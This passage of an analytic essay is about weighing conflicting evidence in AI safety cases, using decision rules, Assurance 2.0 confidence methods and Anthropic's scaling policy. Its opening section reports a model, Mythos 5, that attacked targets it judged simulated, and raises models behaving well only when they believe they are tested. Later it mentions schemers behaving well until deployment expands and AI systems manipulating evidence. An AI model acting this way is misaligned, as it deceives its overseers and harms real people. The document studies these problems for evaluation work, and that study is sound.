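| Effect of thinking that it is a test | Attack rate when it thinks so | Attack rate when it does not | Is the newer model better outside tests? |
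|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| It prevents every attack | 0% | 25% | No |
| Every attack depends on it | 6.25% | 0% | Yes |

All three rows fit the observed rate of 5%. If the model holds back only because it thinks someone is watching, it could be more dangerous in the real world than in testing. It could also be less dangerous, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may see no reason to spare them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for that conclusion. The model's remarks about tests therefore don't show whether 5% is too high or too low an estimate of the real-world rate.

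Rebutting A would require evidence of bad behaviour, such as a newer model that attacked as often as Mythos 5 in a setting it took to be real. Without such evidence, defenders of gluts and defenders of cancellation have no conflict to disagree about. Both can say that A has lost some support and that not-A has gained none. If the doubt removed all support for A, there would be an evidence gap.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Counting how often models mention a test cannot settle this, because a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so, or say so without changing its behaviour. A better method is to keep the task the same and vary what the model has reason to believe about the setting.

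AISI did something similar with Mythos 5. In some replays, it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked no less often. The original attack might be excused on the grounds that the model would have behaved well if it had known the victim was real. This excuse is an undercutting defeater for the inference from the attack to a failure of alignment, and the replays are a reason to reject it. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

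They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, although the same kind of remark weakens good behaviour as evidence of a newer model's safety. These positions are consistent because the two inferences require different assumptions. An attack shows that a model will attack under some conditions, and the replays suggest that telling it the victim is real does not change this. Inferring safety from restraint requires knowing that the model would also hold back under conditions the testers did not create, and the results for Mythos 5 cannot establish that about newer models.

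### What a reader could learn from the record

Suppose a safety case for a newer model includes the defeater "the model holds back only because it thinks it is being tested". It may be that nobody has investigated this doubt, or that one good experiment supports it and an equally good one opposes it. The claim that the model is safe might be unsupported in both situations, but the developers should run an experiment in the first and explain why the experiments disagree in the second. A good record would let a reader tell which situation applies.

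For each doubt, the list of defeaters in the DeepMind review gives the claim under attack, records whether DeepMind itself had raised the doubt, and often includes a suggested repair. This would not be enough, because the list doesn't separate evidence for the doubt from evidence against it, so the same sentence about tests could appear in both files.

The Defeater Cards that Gohar and colleagues propose do better. Their 16 criteria for a card are grouped under the questions who, what, when, where, why and how. A card should include the premises behind a doubt, an assessment of how reliable the evidence for any remedy is, and the whole exchange of challenges and replies. These entries would be mostly empty in the uninvestigated file, but in the other they would describe two experiments with opposite results. A reader could therefore tell conflict from a lack of evidence by reading the full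 card, but might not be able to from its resolution status alone, because both doubts would still be open.

Another weakness of the cards is that each describes a single defeater, and none of the 16 criteria requires a link to defeaters that point the opposite way. In the example of the model that solved 30 of 100 tasks, the doubts about poor tools and leaked answers would be on different cards. A reader who saw only the card about the leak would learn that the score might be too high, but not that it might also be too low. Adding an entry that lists other doubts about the same step would fix this.

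In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) focus on whether the person who approves a system understands the case for it. They worry that developers who are short of time or use AI to write documents may produce a case that looks coherent but that nobody understands. They try out their method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI agent to write code for its products.

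Their method requires two documents. The *Understanding Basis* sets out the positive case, the objections to it and the remaining risk separately. It must also identify and explain any disagreement between the case and outside sources. The *Personal Understanding Statement* is a small safety case in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to decide. It includes a register of what that person does not understand and whether it matters.

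The Understanding Basis separates some conflicts from some gaps. If an outside laboratory's experiment disagreed with the company's, the disagreement would belong in the part about outside sources. If the decision-maker did not know whether talk of tests affects behaviour, that would belong in the register, which records what one person fails to understand. But a person may be equally unsure because there is no evidence or because good experiments disagree. If both experiments were the company's own, the reader would have to find the conflict by comparing the positive case with the objections. The decision-maker could make the conflict easier to find by giving the reason for each entry in the register.

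Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, raise a more basic problem. They argue that safety cases for advanced AI have borrowed the name from engineering without enough of the method. A plane is safe to fly, they say, because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it did not crash in tests. AI developers too often conclude that a model is safe after looking for problems just before deployment and finding none. A superficial search that finds nothing is hardly evidence of safety, and a case that records only "no problems found" does not show how thorough the search was. Feakins and colleagues therefore want evidence about risks from the start of development until the system is retired.

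They also criticise a published AI safety case in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument in between. The DeepMind reviewers found the same fault in the case they examined. This fault affects how people record doubts. If the case never states the link between the evidence and the claim, a reviewer who wants to undercut that link has to attach the doubt to the evidence, as if the test had gone wrong, or to the claim, as if there were reason to think it false. If the newer models' talk of tests were recorded against the claim, it would look like evidence that the models are dangerous.

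Better records of a development process would not by themselves distinguish the two files, since a developer could document every stage and still write only "unresolved" beside the doubt. It might help if reviewers also read a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, as some writers on AI safety have suggested. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected them. That history warrants caution, but it does not show that reading the two cases together would fail.

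The DeepMind reviewers wrote three *counter-cases*, which try to show only that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini will cause severe harm. A successful counter-case therefore undercuts a safety case, while a risk case with good evidence would rebut it. A regulator should check which kind it has received, because a developer can answer a counter-case by supplying the missing support, but to answer a risk case it must also explain the evidence of danger.

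## Deciding whether to deploy on a contested case

A decision-maker who can't tell whether a system is safe can suspend judgment about it, but must still either deploy it or not. Keeping the system off gives up whatever good it would have done, so it is not a neutral choice. Neither view of conflicting evidence settles what to do, so each also needs a decision rule.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI model. Releasing it brings a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 20 if it is unsafe, while not releasing it brings 0. Before any tests, the probability that the model is unsafe is 0.02, which is odds of 1 to 49. One test multiplies these odds by 10, and another divides them by 10. By Bayes's rule, the probability is then 0.02 again, as with the two doctors.

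### Three decision rules

#### Expected value

Under the expected-value rule, the company releases the model if doing so has a higher expected value than not releasing it. If *p* is the probability that the model is unsafe, the expected value of release is

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 20 = 1 − 21*p*.

This is positive only if *p* is below 1/21, or about 0.048. At 0.02 it is 0.58, so the company releases the model.

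The main objection is that the decision depends on a single number, which may leave out what people were most worried about. Here the number is just the prior, and the company would make the same decision if nobody had tested the model. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the Challenger disaster as an example of what can go wrong. Engineers were seriously concerned about how the shuttle's O-ring seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

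#### Burden of proof

Under the burden-of-proof rule, the company may release the model only after establishing that it is safe. If nobody can establish whether it is safe, the company waits.

The rule depends on what "establish" means. If it means showing that the model is at least 95% likely to be safe, the company has done so, because the two tests leave that probability at 98%. The indefeasibility standard of Assurance 2.0 is stricter, since it allows no remaining doubt that could change the decision. The unfavourable test raises such a doubt, so the company has to wait. If the favourable test turned out to be worthless, the probability that the model is unsafe would be 0.17, well above 1/21.

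The main objection to this rule is that it doesn't account for the benefits lost by waiting. Suppose the company faces the same decision about 100 models, and two of them are unsafe, as the prior predicts. Releasing all 100 brings a benefit of 98 and a loss of 40, for a net gain of 58. A company that waits gains nothing until it resolves the conflicts. But if the prior was too low and ten of the models are unsafe, releasing them all brings a benefit of 90 and a loss of 200, for a net loss of 110. The burden-of-proof rule protects the company when the prior is too low, but gives up gains when the prior is accurate.

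#### Caution over a range

Under the cautious rule, the company uses a range of probabilities and chooses the option whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. Decision theorists call this maxmin expected utility.

Two equally strong tests that point in opposite directions leave both ends of a probability range where they started, so their conflict has no effect unless the company sets the range to reflect it. One way is to calculate the probability as if each test in turn were worthless, and use the results as the ends of the range. The probability is 0.17 without the favourable test and 0.002 without the unfavourable one. At 0.17, releasing the model has an expected value of about −2.6, compared with 0 for not releasing it, so the company waits.

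The main objection is that the decision depends entirely on the most pessimistic probability in the range, however far-fetched it is. This way of setting the range also gives the company a reason not to test. An untested model has only the prior of 0.02, so the company would release it, but it would have to wait if two tests disagreed. The company could remove this incentive by giving untested models a wide range from the start, but someone would have to choose how wide.

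The table compares the three rules. It assumes that nothing else about the model is in doubt.

| Tests in the file | Probability that the model is unsafe | Expected value | Burden of proof | Caution over a range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | Release | Wait | Release |
| Favourable only | 0.002 | Release | Release | Release |
| Unfavourable only | 0.17 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Both | 0.02 | Release | Wait | Wait |

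Only the cautious rule gives different answers for no tests and for two that conflict.

### Why a favourable prior matters

If the prior probability that the model is unsafe is 0.5 instead of 0.02, the two tests cancel again and the probability stays at 0.5. Releasing the model has an expected value of −9.5. Even without the unfavourable test, the probability would be 1/11, which is still too high to justify release. So the company waits under all three rules, and whether the tests cancelled doesn't affect its decision.

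When equally strong tests cancel, the expected-value rule leads to release only if the prior was already below 1/21. The dispute about cancellation therefore matters most for systems that people already thought were safe, whose developers are also the most tempted to dismiss an unfavourable test.

A favourable prior can be legitimate, but it needs evidence of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with commercial aircraft, whose critical systems may fail at most about once in a billion hours. Testing one system for that long would take around 115,000 years. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, it has about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without one. But if they are already 95% confident that it has no critical faults, they can expect about 10*n* more hours without a critical failure. That confidence comes from evidence about how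 the software was designed, built and checked.

A conflict between tests can also weaken the argument behind the prior. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report includes a formula for the risk that a safety argument is mistaken:

*R* = *P* × *R*(ok) + (1 − *P*) × *R*(not ok).

*P* is the probability that the argument is correct, *R*(ok) is the risk if it is correct, and *R*(not ok) is the risk without the argument. If *R*(ok) is 0.02, *R*(not ok) is 0.1 and *P* is 0.8, the overall risk is 0.036 and the company releases the model. Suppose the laboratory whose tests disagreed also supplied much of the evidence for the prior, and the disagreement lowers *P* to 0.6. The risk rises to 0.052, which is above 1/21, so the company waits even under the expected-value rule.

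### What to find out next

So far the company has had to decide at once, but it can usually learn more first. The *value of information* is how much better the company expects to do if it learns something before deciding.

Assume a working test is right ten times out of eleven, whether or not the model is safe, so its result multiplies or divides the odds of safety by 10. A faulty test gives a random result.

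For a company that has no tests, releasing the model now is worth 0.58. If the company runs a working test first, there is an 11% chance of an unfavourable result, in which case it won't release the model, and an 89% chance of a favourable result, which makes releasing the model worth 0.96. Testing first is therefore worth 0.89 × 0.96, or about 0.85. The value of the information is the difference, 0.27.

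A company may instead have two tests that disagree because one was faulty, without knowing which. Finding out which is also worth 0.27, because the company again ends up with the result of one working test. The chance that the favourable test was the faulty one is only 11%, because the model is probably safe and an unfavourable result is therefore more likely to be a mistake.

The company could instead run a third test. If tests of this kind are faulty half the time, an unfavourable result multiplies the odds by only about 2.4. The probability that the model is unsafe would rise to 0.046, still just below 1/21. The test is worth nothing because the company would release the model whatever the result.

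| State of the evidence | Next step | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | Run a working test | 0.27 |
| Two tests disagree, and one was faulty | Find out which was faulty | 0.27 |
| Two tests disagree, and one was faulty | Run another test that has a 50% chance of being faulty | 0 |

A company with no evidence should run a test, but a company with conflicting evidence should usually start by examining the tests it already has. If it finds that both were working and disagreed by chance, a third working test is worth 0.27, the same as a first one.

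This calculation also narrows the gap between the expected-value and burden-of-proof rules. If it costs less than 0.27 to find out which test was faulty, a company that follows expected value should wait too. The rules still differ if the investigation would cost more than that or couldn't identify the faulty test.

Finding the faulty test can change the decision only if the prior is between 1/201 and 1/3. Below 1/201, the company would release the model even if the unfavourable test were right. Above 1/3, it would not release the model even if the favourable test were right, so at a prior of 0.5 it should spend its time making the model safer rather than looking for the faulty test.

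Making the model safer is often better than only measuring the risk. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI development depends on what developers do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

Some developers do accept delays for the sake of safety. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also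 paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Two weeks may be enough to find a fault in a test, but probably not to design and run a new one.

### Releasing a system in stages

The company could also release the model to a few users first. Aviation works in a similar way. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that when a new type of aircraft enters service, regulators need assurance only for the first few months and the first few aircraft, not yet for the lifetime of the whole fleet. Experience with those aircraft then supports the next stage.

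If the company releases the model to 10% of its users, both the benefit and the possible harm may be a tenth as large. The threshold would then still be 1/21, so a small release is not automatically a better choice. Releasing in stages helps because the company can stop if something goes wrong.

Suppose the model has a 0.1 probability of being unsafe. Releasing it to everyone at once has an expected value of −1.1. Now suppose that releasing it to 10% of users first would reveal any problem after a tenth of the harm. If the model is safe (probability 0.9), the company goes on to gain the full benefit of 1. If it is unsafe, the company loses 2 and stops the release. The expected value of the staged release is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7.

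This works only if the harm grows with the number of users and shows up early. A model that helps one user build a weapon could cause the full harm in the first stage, and a scheming model might behave well until the company expanded its use. In both cases the expected value is again −1.1.

Staging also changes what the company has to prove, since it can start with a claim about a small release. Barrett and colleagues found something similar when they tried out their method for assessing a decision-maker's understanding. When people had trouble understanding one part of a decision, such as the system or its safety case, changing another part sometimes solved the problem.

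### Confidence after the doubts are resolved

In the method Bloomfield and Rushby published in December 2025, assessors first check the logic of a safety case and resolve its defeaters, except for any they accept as residual risks. They put a number on their confidence in each claim only after that. The company with two conflicting tests would not get a figure of 98%, or any other figure, until it had dealt with the unfavourable test.

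Confidence in a claim is an assessor's probability that the claim is true, and *doubt* is 1 minus confidence. Assessors start with the evidence and work up the tree. Their confidence in a parent claim depends on how its subclaims are related. The table shows four possibilities for three subclaims, each with a confidence of 0.95.

| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
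|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and they may depend on one another | Add the doubts: 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15 | At least 0.85 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.857 |
| Each covers a different, equally important set of circumstances | Average the confidences | 0.95 |
| Each is an independent reason to believe the whole claim | Multiply the doubts: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.9999 |

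The first calculation, the *sum of doubts*, would suit a company that has to show that its model lacks three dangerous skills, any one of which would make it unsafe. In the worst case the three doubts don't overlap, so the probability that the model is unsafe is 0.15, which is too high for release in our example. To bring the total below 1/21, the company would need a confidence of more than 98.4% in each subclaim.

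Averaging the doubts would be wrong here because a model could have all three dangerous skills at once, and averaging suits circumstances that exclude one another, such as different operating conditions. Multiplying the doubts would be worse, since evidence that a model lacks one skill does not make up for doubt about another. Only the last row of the table meets the company's threshold, so an assessor who chose the wrong calculation could reverse the decision.

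Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum of doubts for general use, although they proposed it. Because doubts accumulate at each level, confidence in the top claim is always very low. With 20 subclaims, each at 0.95 confidence, it falls to 0. They also complain that the result hardly depends on the structure of the argument. But they still consider the method a useful warning sign, because it is very sensitive to a weak subclaim.

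Bloomfield and Rushby apply the newer method to an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A company claims that it can take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. To do so, it must detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise its safety case and remove the system. Assessors were 48%, 81% and 56% confident in these steps. Their doubts add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0 in the whole claim. Multiplying the three confidence figures gives 22%, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is exactly right because each figure is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

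At each step, assessors also multiply by their confidence in the side-claim. Suppose that testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. But if the assessors are only 90% confident in the side-claim that the two methods are independent and adequate, overall confidence falls to about 89.5%, lower than the 95% that testing alone seemed to provide.

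The method leaves open what happens if the company can't explain the unfavourable test and wants to accept it as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors either ignore a residual risk, if it is truly negligible, or quantify it. This doubt could raise the probability of an unsafe model to 0.17, so it isn't negligible. The company would have to quantify it, and would then be weighing the conflict after all.

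The final figure therefore works best as an aid to the decision. In a presentation on assurance cases, NCC Group (2024) says the purpose of such calculations is to explore "assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict". An evaluator still has to judge whether the system is adequately safe.

### Graydon and Holloway's critique

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA examined 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, five used networks of conditional probabilities, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results when safety practitioners used them. The people who proposed the methods usually gave one example with a plausible answer instead of running experiments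 or studying past cases.

Graydon and Holloway changed the details of those examples and got implausible answers. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several of these counterexamples and explain why they think their own method avoids them.

#### One weak subclaim among many

Suppose a claim has 20 subclaims, 19 with high confidence and one with very low confidence. Under many methods, the 19 outweigh the one, so the claim looks well supported. If evidence against the claim replaces the weak subclaim, the 19 still outweigh it.

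Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such a case would never reach the calculation stage. Nobody would label the weak subclaim "true", so the claim above it would be unsupported. The contrary evidence would be a defeater, which the developers would have to resolve first. This is a good reply, but it means people have to settle the conflict without using the calculation.

#### Dividing a subclaim

If two subclaims have confidences of 95% and 50%, their average confidence is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten parts, each with 95% confidence, raises the average to 90.9% without adding any evidence.

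Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived and say that ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one. That may be true of tests, but a developer could still assign 95% to each part. A better answer is that their formula weights each subclaim by its share of the total concern, so the average stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the weight of the original subclaim.

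#### An incomplete list of hazards

In another example, a developer argues that a system is safe because it has dealt with every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety under the method they were criticising fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the list as a side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it, so confidence in safety would fall from 89.9% to 0.009%. They say that in practice assessors would already have rejected the argument.

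These replies address the counterexamples, but not the complaint that nobody has shown the methods work in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby give worked examples in their report, but no controlled experiment or historical study. They admit that the probabilities in one example were "plucked from the air", and that few practitioners in surveys showed much enthusiasm for quantitative methods.

Describing likelihood in words can also cause problems. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which different interpretations of "fair chance" contributed to a major strategic failure.

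### Anthropic's criteria for deployment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, combines elements of the expected-value and burden-of-proof rules. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

For its own decisions, Anthropic comes closest to weighing expected value. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, where it must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so, why. The policy sets no figure like 1/21 for this comparison.

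Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are closer to the burden-of-proof rule. It recommends that once a model could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, its developer should make a "strong argument" that it will not. While the risk is merely plausible, this argument can rely heavily on the model's limited capabilities. Those limits were also METR's main reason for agreeing that the current risk is low. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends a much higher standard of evidence. It also wants developers to consider that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence, a possibility that would undercut many favourable tests at once.

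Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is an objection to the burden-of-proof rule, because it implies that waiting may not prevent the harm. In our example, not releasing the model would no longer be worth 0, because a competitor might release a more dangerous one.

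The argument has less force when no competitor is close behind, and the policy reflects this. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it commits to requiring a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed as long as it believes it has a significant lead. So the burden of proof Anthropic accepts depends on its competitors as well as on the evidence about its own model.

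When reviewers disagree, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. They receive the report and the internal feedback, then share both with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

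Anthropic asks external reviewers to state where they disagree with its main claims, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to resolve those disagreements before deployment. An external review may also finish after the board and the trust have seen the report, though Anthropic hopes to change this.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed open doubts as "limitations" alongside its overall assessment. One is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Under Assurance 2.0, the company would have to refute each of these doubts or explain why it is small enough to accept. Anthropic also describes some dangers as "unlikely" and others as "somewhat unlikely". Either phrase could mean a probability of 3% or 15%, and the threshold in our example lies between the two.

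Anthropic has sometimes acted on a doubt without first deciding whether it was correct. Under an earlier version of the policy, the company had to write a case about the risks of misalignment once a model passed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. So it published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised to do for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is sensible when a precaution is easy to take, because the company doesn't have to settle the disputed question first. But a report doesn't make a model any safer to release, and precautions that do, such as a long delay, are much more burdensome.
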